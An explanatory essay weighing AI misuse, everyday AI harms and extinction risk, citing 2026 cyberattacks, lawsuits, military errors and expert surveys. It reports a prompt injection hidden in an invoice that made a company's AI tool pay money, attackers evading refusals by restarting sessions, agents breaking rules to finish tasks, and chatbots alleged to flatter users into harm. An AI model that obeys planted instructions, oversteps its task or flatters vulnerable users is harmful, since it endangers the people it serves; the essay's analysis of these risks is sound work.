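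The second row is probably too pessimistic, since newcomers would tend to be less skilled and victims would learn from experience. The third row therefore uses a lower success rate of one in a thousand. That removes nine-tenths of the damage but still leaves three times as much as before automation. To bring the damage back down to $500,000, defenders would have to hold attackers to one success in 3,000 attempts.

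### Misuse on record in 2026

Events in late 2026 looked much like the second row. On 24 November the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers had combined software that security professionals use to test clients' defences with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to other models. In these attacks, an AI agent searches everything the target has exposed to the internet, tries each weak point and adjusts when an attempt fails.

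*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the officials found nothing new in the weaknesses. They thought that standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything they had seen, and that the attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. But they also called the tools "an uplift in capability". Both can be true, because attackers who can quickly try many more targets put unprotected systems in much greater danger, even without a new way to break in.

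"A marked rise" is vague, and press accounts of the officials' post give no figure. Only three weeks earlier, the agency's chief, Richard Horne, had predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents. At that time, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in step with the number of weaknesses AI was uncovering, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). An agency that learns of attacks from their victims is bound to hear about them late, so both accounts may be accurate.

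Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, as Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is at least seven times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count covers all unauthorised access, and a single break-in at a shared supplier can produce reports from many firms.

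On 5 December the FBI warned of largely automated attacks on government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes agents that quickly link several minor configuration mistakes until they have an administrator's powers. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order directs agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term is not a claim about how clever the software is. The FBI named no culprits and did not specify which agencies they had targeted. Nobody has yet shown how many of these attacks would have happened with older tools.

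Propaganda has been a less impressive use of AI. On 8 October OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, October 2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention. AI makes text easier to produce but does not ensure that people read it, and the more successful Russian campaign also had an office and staff.

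Individual cases of AI fraud are easier to find than totals. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations, of senior colleagues, which the employee took for real. Bengio and colleagues concluded in their 2026 assessment that scams, blackmail and sexual imagery made with AI were well documented, but that there was limited systematic data on how common and severe they were.

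Sexual deepfakes became a mass phenomenon at the start of 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began asking it to undress people in photographs. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (January 2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample, and its total may include images of people who had consented. Even a much smaller number would be a serious harm, and users needed no hacking or expertise to cause it, only a typed request to a popular product.

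### What models can do in tests

Official statistics on harm arrive late, so governments also measure what models could do for an attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether models can attack them from start to finish. One of its earlier ranges requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

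AISI spent five months building a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, without planting any flaws for the models to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). With the safeguards against hacking switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all twelve runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, released months earlier, failed every time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

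Zero Energy was smaller than most corporate networks and had no security staff watching for intruders, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The NCSC therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could get into some British company networks. It also expects open models, whose safeguards anyone can remove, to reach comparable ability during 2027.

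For biological weapons, nearly all the evidence comes from tests and models of what might happen. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used a system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. But these were designs on a computer, and making and spreading such a substance is a separate problem.

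*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the people with models completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance. The model group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so a modest benefit is still possible, and the study tested only models from mid-2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

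### What 272 experts feared most

Specialists rank misuse first among AI risks, but only narrowly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, a year before the wave of attacks described above.

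Each expert chose the three risks that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). The loss of a shared sense of reality and "dangerous capabilities" tied at 21.6%. With three choices among 24 risks, the average risk would be chosen by 12.5% of experts. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen about twice as often as that, but nearly three-quarters of the experts left them out of their top three.

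The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, this time only for risks they knew about. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average was 21% if nobody took additional precautions and 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective ones. A million deaths counted as a catastrophe, but so did $100 billion in financial losses, which hackers might cause without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues had originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion and raised it after finding that some risks already did more damage than that every year.

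They also caution that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. It supports treating misuse as a leading danger, but the experts gave almost the same chance of catastrophe (21.5%) to dangerous capabilities, a category that includes harm from misaligned systems.

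### The Argument from Human Frailty

Some people go further than the misuse reply and hold that human failings are the whole problem. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. The failings they have in mind include malice, and also ignorance, recklessness and wishful thinking, whether in the people who design AI, use it or regulate it. Slightly condensed, their reconstruction runs:

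1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. If people can reduce the risk by doing something they already have reason to do, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which an AGI or superintelligence takes over.

The argument's conclusion is that AI takeover scenarios deserve few resources. Swoboda and colleagues accept an important part of the argument, that better design, use and regulation would prevent many serious harms, but they doubt that the conclusion follows. Good reasons to make these improvements are not reasons to neglect takeover scenarios unless doing both would take too many resources, and nobody has shown that it would. It may also be impossible to tell which failings in design, use and regulation matter most without studying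 takeover scenarios. For instance, an engineer who leaves an AI agent running over a weekend is careless only if agents can do something terrible in that time.

They also question the opening premise. Research groups that have never met might each publish something harmless that becomes dangerous when combined with the others' work. AI systems might also contribute to the research. A defender can call all of this carelessness, but only by defining "human failing" so broadly that the claim offers no guidance.

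The remaining objections from Swoboda and colleagues concern whether people can be trusted to fix themselves. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. If leading experts can be that wrong, a plan that relies on human judgement improving in time looks optimistic. Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond to a dangerous superintelligence. This will not persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. But the Argument from Human Frailty is meant to show that we can set the question aside, not that superintelligence is a fantasy, and setting it aside is hard to justify if we would get only one chance to respond.

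### Whether preventing misuse is safety work

Much AI safety research is about dangers other than AGI taking over, including misuse, so the misuse reply is not a reason to dismiss AI safety, though people often use it that way. To keep a model from helping criminals, a developer has to find out what the model can do, train it to refuse certain requests, test whether a determined user can get around the refusals, and watch for abuse after release. Franzen, though sceptical about extinction, sees "tremendous value" in political solutions and industry cooperation on AI security.

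The technical problems overlap as well. When a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malware and a criminal gets it to help anyway, the model is doing something its makers did not intend, which is misalignment by the definition used here. This happens often. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike describes attackers getting round the safeguards of older open models by starting a new session and trying again when the model refuses.

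Preventing misuse can conflict with keeping AI under human control. A model that does whatever its user asks is easy to correct and stop, but it will also help a user who wants to do harm. Preventing that means building the model to refuse some requests, and people who worry about loss of control have reason to want those exceptions kept narrow.

A conflict over access is harder to settle. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points out in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that fear of misuse leads people to restrict powerful models to trusted users, while fear of concentrated power leads them to make the models widely available. For cybersecurity, he leans towards wide access. Small hospitals and town halls cannot afford staff to install every update and watch their networks all night, but they could afford AI agents to do it, so he expects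 AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end. David Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Barak also allows that attackers may adopt AI earlier, so the two views are closer than they seem, but an eventual advantage for defenders would not protect hospitals attacked before then.

Barak is less sure of the balance for biological weapons. An attacker needs materials and equipment as well as information, and has to use them without being noticed. But open models keep improving, so he sees refusals to answer dangerous questions as a way to gain time for other defences, such as early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

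Hardly any of that work, or of updating old software, takes place in an AI laboratory. The most useful lesson of the misuse reply for people who work on AI safety is that, if the nearest danger is a criminal with a cheap open model, much of any new funding should go to hospital IT departments and public health agencies, which also protect people from ordinary hackers and natural epidemics. Developers still have a large share of the work, because a safeguard in one widely used model can block many kinds of misuse at once. Refusals by Grok, for example, would have prevented X users from making millions of sexualised images with it.

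### When agents act on loose instructions

The misuse reply depends on being able to tell a person misusing a machine from a machine misbehaving. This is easy when the person chooses every step, but harder when someone gives an agent a goal and leaves it to work out the steps itself.

Loui described an attack in which a person named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without saying which services to examine or how. Within ninety minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how a website handled database queries. This is plainly misuse, since a person picked the victim and wanted the break-in, but the agent made most of the decisions that hackers used to make.

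In a hypothetical sequel, the attacker wants only to copy patient records quietly and sell them. While looking for a better way in, the agent reaches a supplier's system and knocks out the pharmacies of forty hospitals. The attacker did not want this, because it draws the attention of the police. The break-in is misuse, but the pharmacy failure during it is also misalignment, because neither the user nor the model's makers intended it. The attacker is responsible for both, but a safety researcher who studied only misuse or only misalignment would miss part of what went wrong.

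Saeri and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when sorting risks. Their category for weapons and cyberattacks covers harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, while their category for dangerous capabilities covers harm that could come from misuse, misalignment or accident. They acknowledge that the categories overlap in practice, and that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

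An agent can exceed its instructions even when nobody involved is a criminal, as Claude models did when they attacked real companies during authorised tests. Barak calls the usual pattern "bounded misalignment". In his view, current models misunderstand a task, or push so hard to finish it that they break rules any sensible user would have wanted them to keep, but they do not pretend to work on it while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. He thinks this makes them easier to supervise, because one model can monitor another with little fear that the two will conspire, but he warns that such failures could still be extremely harmful when the stakes are high. The longer an agent runs and the vaguer its instructions, the more decisions it makes that nobody requested or checked.

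In one case from the FBI's December warning, a company lets its AI tool read incoming email and invoices, and an outsider hides instructions in one of them. The tool then makes a payment that the company never approved. The outsider is misusing the company's AI system, and the system is also failing to do what the company wants.

Some remedies depend on whether such a case is misuse or misalignment. Police can arrest a fraudster, and the prospect of prison may deter others, but there is nobody to deter when an honest user's agent goes too far. Other remedies would restrain both a hijacked agent and one that goes too far on its own. For example, the FBI advises companies to require human approval before a tool that reads outside messages can move money, and to give automated accounts short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

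## Harms from ordinary use, and the critics who put them first

AI can do serious harm without an attacker or an agent that exceeds its instructions. Biased decisions are the longest-studied example. They often begin when a developer wants to predict something hard to measure and predicts something easier instead. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who examined software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. But the health system had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software rated black patients as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that fixing this would raise the share of black patients among those picked from 17.7%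 to 46.5%.

Surveillance can do harm even when the software makes no mistakes. Watching people used to take a lot of staff, and AI removes much of that need. People who think someone may be watching also start to censor themselves, whether or not anyone is. Kasirzadeh cites qualitative research from Uganda and Zimbabwe as evidence of this, though such research can't show how common it is.

People lose work to AI through thousands of separate decisions by employers, each perhaps sensible for the firm that makes it. Butterick, a lawyer for plaintiffs in several AI lawsuits, worries in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI will also concentrate wealth by strengthening existing trends, even without bad actors or malfunctions. The mechanism is plausible, but the employment studies described earlier disagree about how much work AI has destroyed so far.

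### Chatbots that agree too readily

A chatbot that agrees with its users and sounds sympathetic is pleasant to talk to, so people come back to it. This is harmless for most of them, but someone who is developing a delusion or thinking about suicide may badly need to hear disagreement.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which led people to trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The complaints say ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing information with their parents. Seven of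 the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to the Platformer newsletter's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that everything in the complaints may predate that release. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

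No court has yet tested these allegations. The states may never get a ruling on the facts, since such cases often settle. In August, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media by agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures.

Even if every incident in the complaints happened as the states describe it, the complaints would not show how dangerous ChatGPT is for a typical user. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and one in a million goes terribly wrong. That would be 100 disasters a day, enough for years of lawsuits, although 99.9999% of the conversations did no such harm. To judge the product as a whole, one would also need to know how many distressed people it helped, and what would have happened to the others without it. A company can still be at fault for a rare failure that it could have foreseen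 and cheaply prevented, and the states allege that OpenAI did foresee these harms.

### Wrong answers about voting

Language models sometimes state false things as fluently as true ones, an error known as hallucination. Questions about voting are hard for them because the rules differ from state to state and change between elections. A model has probably learned several answers to the same question, most of them out of date. A voter who asks about a deadline can't easily tell whether the model's answer is correct.

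Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that 14% of the chatbots' October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the public website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

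McQue also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information. That comes to roughly a fifth of all adults, though most of their searches are not about elections.

The test is better evidence than a lawsuit because the testers counted the errors and can repeat the count. But it measured only the chatbots' answers, and nobody has shown how many people missed a deadline or went to the wrong polling place because of them. Such errors matter most in close local races, where a few dozen votes can decide the result. The gap between the chatbots' error rates suggests that present technology could fix much of the problem.

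### Faulty information in war

According to a CNN investigation described in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to analyse the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. American forces prepared to board it, and aircraft had already taken off when officials looked into the report and cancelled the operation. The phrase "almost started a war" comes from one of CNN's sources. Campbell's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (2026) also relies on what those sources told CNN, so the account is sourced reporting rather than an official finding.

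On 28 February, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a figure of more than 170, mostly students. American forces had been choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends what to attack.

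American intelligence had years earlier identified the school's site as military. Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it.

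Maven's share of the blame is uncertain. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved. The analyst's note would have been just as hard to find without AI. But AI did change the pace of the war. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reported that the software helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners could have checked many of the targets beforehand, but at that pace a human check can easily become a formality. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Maven project, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that he also said the military had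 let targeting decline as a career for two decades. Few specialists were therefore left to question Maven's output when it was introduced.

In both military cases, people trusted a system to do something it could not reliably do. A more capable model might have read the manifest correctly, but it could not have warned anyone about a note it had no access to.

### Why some critics put these harms first

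The people who want to deal with such harms first agree on much of the list but give different reasons.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the research institute Gebru founded, are mainly concerned with power and accountability. In their 2023 reply to the pause letter, Gebru and Bender argued that responsibility lies with the companies that build AI systems. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing label for a jumble of technologies, and that people who expect it to save the world exaggerate what it can do, as do people who expect it to end the world. If the main concern is power, greater accuracy does not solve the problem and may make it worse, because a face-recognition system that never makes mistakes gives a police state more power than one that often does. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that his concerns differed from Gebru's, which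 he did not consider "existentially serious".

In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), by contrast, Branko Marcetic argues that AI does immense harm because it is "flawed, error-ridden technology" that institutions are forcing into every part of life. His examples include Minab, the Chinese ship, and college students who hand their thinking over to chatbots. He considers the debate about superintelligence largely beside the point, though he does not say that people should ignore the subject.

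Some of Marcetic's claims go further than the evidence. He writes that AI was "directly responsible" for mass deaths in war, but the investigators of the Minab strike listed over-reliance on AI alongside bad intelligence and old images. He also writes that 95% of students have turned to AI to do assignments for them. The headline of the article he links to, however, describes students as using AI "with assignments", which could mean anything from checking grammar to handing in an essay written by AI.

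The ship is an awkward example for his title, because the destruction in that case was hypothetical. Marcetic argues that boarding the vessel could have led to a war between the United States and China, which could have turned nuclear and threatened human survival. That may be right, but people reason the same way about superintelligence when they argue that an outcome that has never happened, and whose probability is unknown, deserves attention because it would be so terrible.

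Jacobin itself did not have a single view. A week before Marcetic's article, Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), by Leigh Phillips, warned the left against dismissing the danger as an exaggeration that suits the technology companies. A week before that, Garrison Lovely had counted extreme disruption of the labour market among AI's existential risks in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). (It would qualify only if the damage were permanent.)

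In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) argues that policymakers should work out which harms are most likely and start there. He finds ample evidence of harm from biased automation but only flimsy evidence that AI is on its way to superintelligence. He also thinks that belief in AGI is itself dangerous, because someone who expects superhuman machines in a few years will be too ready to trust the brittle ones on sale now. The analysts in the two military cases did trust their software too much, though nobody has shown that they believed in AGI. Salvaggio's description of AI as "hopelessly stupid" has become much less accurate in the year since he wrote it, but his warning about misplaced trust still applies, since people tend to check a system less as it gets better.

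Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, is the mildest of these critics. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but that he has about a thousand other worries over things that are already going to happen. Whether the apocalypse takes attention away from those worries is a separate, empirical question. His main example is jobs. He wants policies that encourage firms to use AI to help employees do more, which he calls augmentation, instead of replacing them. He also thinks that AI is damaging schools but might become a universal tutor, and it is hard to choose well between those outcomes if people ask only whether AI will kill us all.

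These critics would respond very differently to an AI that never made mistakes. It would resolve most of Marcetic's complaint. Mollick would still want to know what employers did with it, and Gebru, Bender and Hanna would probably be more worried.

### Certainty and scale

The best argument for giving present harms priority is that we know they exist. A health service that repairs biased software can check whether the right patients now get care, and a charity can repeat the voting test. A programme to prevent extinction cannot be checked this way, because if humanity is still here in 2050, people will disagree about whether the programme worked or there was never any danger.

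A well-established harm can still lack a reliable remedy. Everyone agrees that chatbots should not encourage teenagers to kill themselves, and OpenAI built protections for teenagers, but Common Sense Media found that some of them did not work as intended. Salvaggio's rule of starting with the most likely harms also needs a limit, because the most likely harm from AI on any given day is probably a mildly wrong answer to an unimportant question.

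There is also a moral reason to put present harms first, which is that they already have victims. The families in Minab can say who died and demand an explanation from somebody, and people wronged by an unfair system have a claim to redress that nobody yet has for a future disaster. Those claims are a good reason to compensate people and hold officials to account, but a weaker reason to put present harms first when deciding what to prevent, because prevention in either case protects people who have not yet been hurt. If extinction came within ten years, as some researchers fear, most of the victims would be people alive today.

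Scale and irreversibility, however, are reasons to give weight to extinction risk. Any death is irreversible for the person who dies and for the family, but a society can still learn from Minab, connect its databases and train more targeting specialists. People have made most technologies safe through this kind of trial and error, which cannot work for extinction because nobody would be left to learn from it.

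### Why AlgorithmWatch distrusts the sums

People often compare harms of different sizes by expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, as in the earlier example of a hacker who might take $50,000. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, objects to using this method for extinction. Müller and Spielkamp set out its reasons in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* in September 2025, and a hypothetical choice illustrates them. Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. One repairs faulty medical software and will certainly save 1,000 lives. The other slightly reduces the chance of extinction.

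| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting 8 billion people alive today | Expected lives saved, counting a trillion future people as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | About 1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | About 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | About 1 | About 100 |

If we count only people alive today, the extinction programme saves more lives in expectation than repairing medical software when it cuts the risk by more than one in 8 million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the answer depends on a guess. With a trillion future people, a cut of about one in a billion is enough. If we assume a thousand trillion future people, the extinction programme in the bottom row saves about 100,000 lives in expectation and comes out ahead again. For any reduction above zero, a large enough number of future people makes the repair of medical software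 look unimportant.

Müller and Spielkamp call this false precision. Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI come from asking experts about something that has never happened, whereas the probability that a coin lands heads comes from many tosses. Müller and Spielkamp also object that such calculations only look neutral. Deaths are easier to quantify than dignity, so a calculation that counts only lives leaves out violations of rights, and they think benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh those violations. They accept that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks, but they reject reasoning that lets those risks override everything else.

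A defender of the calculations can drop the right-hand column entirely and count only people alive today. Müller and Spielkamp cite an estimate of about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, from researchers who describe such figures as highly unstable. If the catastrophe was extinction, a programme that reduced the chance from 5% to 4.99% would save an expected 800,000 of those people. If the estimate was fifty times too high and the programme's effect fifty times smaller, it would still save an expected 16,000, far more than the medical software.

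The defender can also point out that people often have only opinions to go on. A minister deciding whether to ban chatbots for teenagers has few if any earlier bans to learn from, and has to make a judgement whether or not anyone writes down a probability. Many philosophers treat rights as limits on what a government may do to people. A government that respects those limits still has to decide how to divide the rest of its budget, and the size of a danger seems relevant to that decision. AlgorithmWatch could reply that governments also have a duty to protect people's rights, and that this costs money, which leaves less of the budget free than the defender assumes.

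The rest of AlgorithmWatch's objection is still serious. The 5% is an estimate of the danger, but the comparison needs an estimate of how much a particular programme would reduce it. Even if the risk of extinction is high, a programme may do nothing to reduce it. Like Price's low bar, the calculation can therefore justify spending something on the danger but cannot settle how much.

Müller and Spielkamp also accuse people who worry about superintelligence of treating its arrival as inevitable, which leaves only the question of how to align it with human values. This fairly describes much of what AI companies say, but it does not fit the people who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, who wanted governments to step in if the companies would not stop voluntarily.

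### When ordinary harms add up

Kasirzadeh doubts that the two kinds of risk are separate enough to force a choice. Most writing about extinction assumes what she calls a decisive risk, in which an extremely capable system causes a sudden catastrophe. Toby Ord, for example, describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment. Kasirzadeh also proposes an accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it collapses permanently after a shock it would once have survived.

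She takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A local failure spreads along connections, as when the loss of one power station overloads its neighbours. Other failures build on it, and one AI system's errors become another's input. Past some threshold, the damage keeps growing on its own.

Her main illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it nearly impossible to agree on facts, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot and nobody believes official announcements, so governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No system in the story is a superintelligence. Ordinary uses of AI create the conditions for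 the collapse, but an attacker's misuse of it is the trigger.

Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly people repair the damage. Suppose a society has 100 points of resilience and needs at least 60 to survive a certain shock, and AI takes away 6 points a year. If new laws, courts and institutions restore 6 points a year, the society can survive the shock whenever it comes. If they restore only 4, resilience falls below 60 in the twenty-first year, and from then on the shock would destroy the society.

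The obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that damage can spread across the world, but it is poor evidence that such damage would be permanent, because the world economy recovered within a few years.

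Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it is realistic, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. Realism is a reason to study the idea, but she gives no probability and doesn't say where the threshold lies. Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar path, in which human rights violations lead to the erosion of democracy and then to a world that cannot coordinate against existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as misalignment but give no evidence for the comparison, which is the kind of guess they criticise in others. Each additional step also makes a particular path less likely. If each of their three steps had a 30% chance of following from the one before, the whole path would have a less than 3% chance, though there may be many such paths.

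Even with those doubts, Kasirzadeh's distinction weakens the case for choosing one side. Someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to want voters to get accurate information and armies to check their targets, because a society that cannot do these things will handle a dangerous AI badly. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI development and a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators monitor risks to the whole banking system.

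The distinction does not make every present harm existential. Kasirzadeh herself says that many social risks have no existential implications, and the software that passed over sick black patients was wrong whether or not it brought civilisation closer to collapse. It also does not settle how to divide a budget. But the either-or choice is already less common in practice than in opinion pieces. Idaho's October complaint against OpenAI listed lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in a single sentence. Some of the states' demands would also restrict self-improving AI models unless developers could show that the models were aligned with human values.

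## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

The distraction claim is at least ten years old and still popular. The science writer Philip Ball put it in a title in September 2026, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), and Ethan Mollick complained to Mills that doom hype was "stealing all the attention". Most people who make the claim don't say how the distraction works. Swoboda and colleagues supplied a mechanism, drawing on Nature's 2023 editorial and on critics such as Timnit Gebru and the philosopher David Thorstad. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

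1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
4. Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at AI systems that may come later.

A second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would lead people to neglect present harms. They find the argument largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and campaigns on extinction risk, so his employer has a stake in the answer. Much of their reasoning still holds up, but in places it relies heavily on a single anecdote.

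### What the critics say now

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". A machine that could solve any problem would seem to deserve priority over every particular problem. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed worries about the climate costs of AI, arguing that people are bad at coordinating on climate change. On this reasoning, we should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. AI Now notes that people who promised technical fixes in the past at least had to show how the fix would work.

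AI Now adds that warnings of extinction often have the same result as these promises. It argues that they make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage the idea that America must keep these systems from China, and reduce policy to a debate over whether to speed up or slow down. A nurse who wants a say in how her hospital uses AI has no obvious place in that debate.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and veteran critic of language models, puts more of the blame on the people giving the warnings. He wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) on 10 September, when a former Anthropic researcher's predictions of extinction were being widely reported. He argues that a decade of "Doomer" talk has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power is itself highly dangerous. He writes that venture capitalists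 "toss in billions more" every time someone warns that AI will kill us all.

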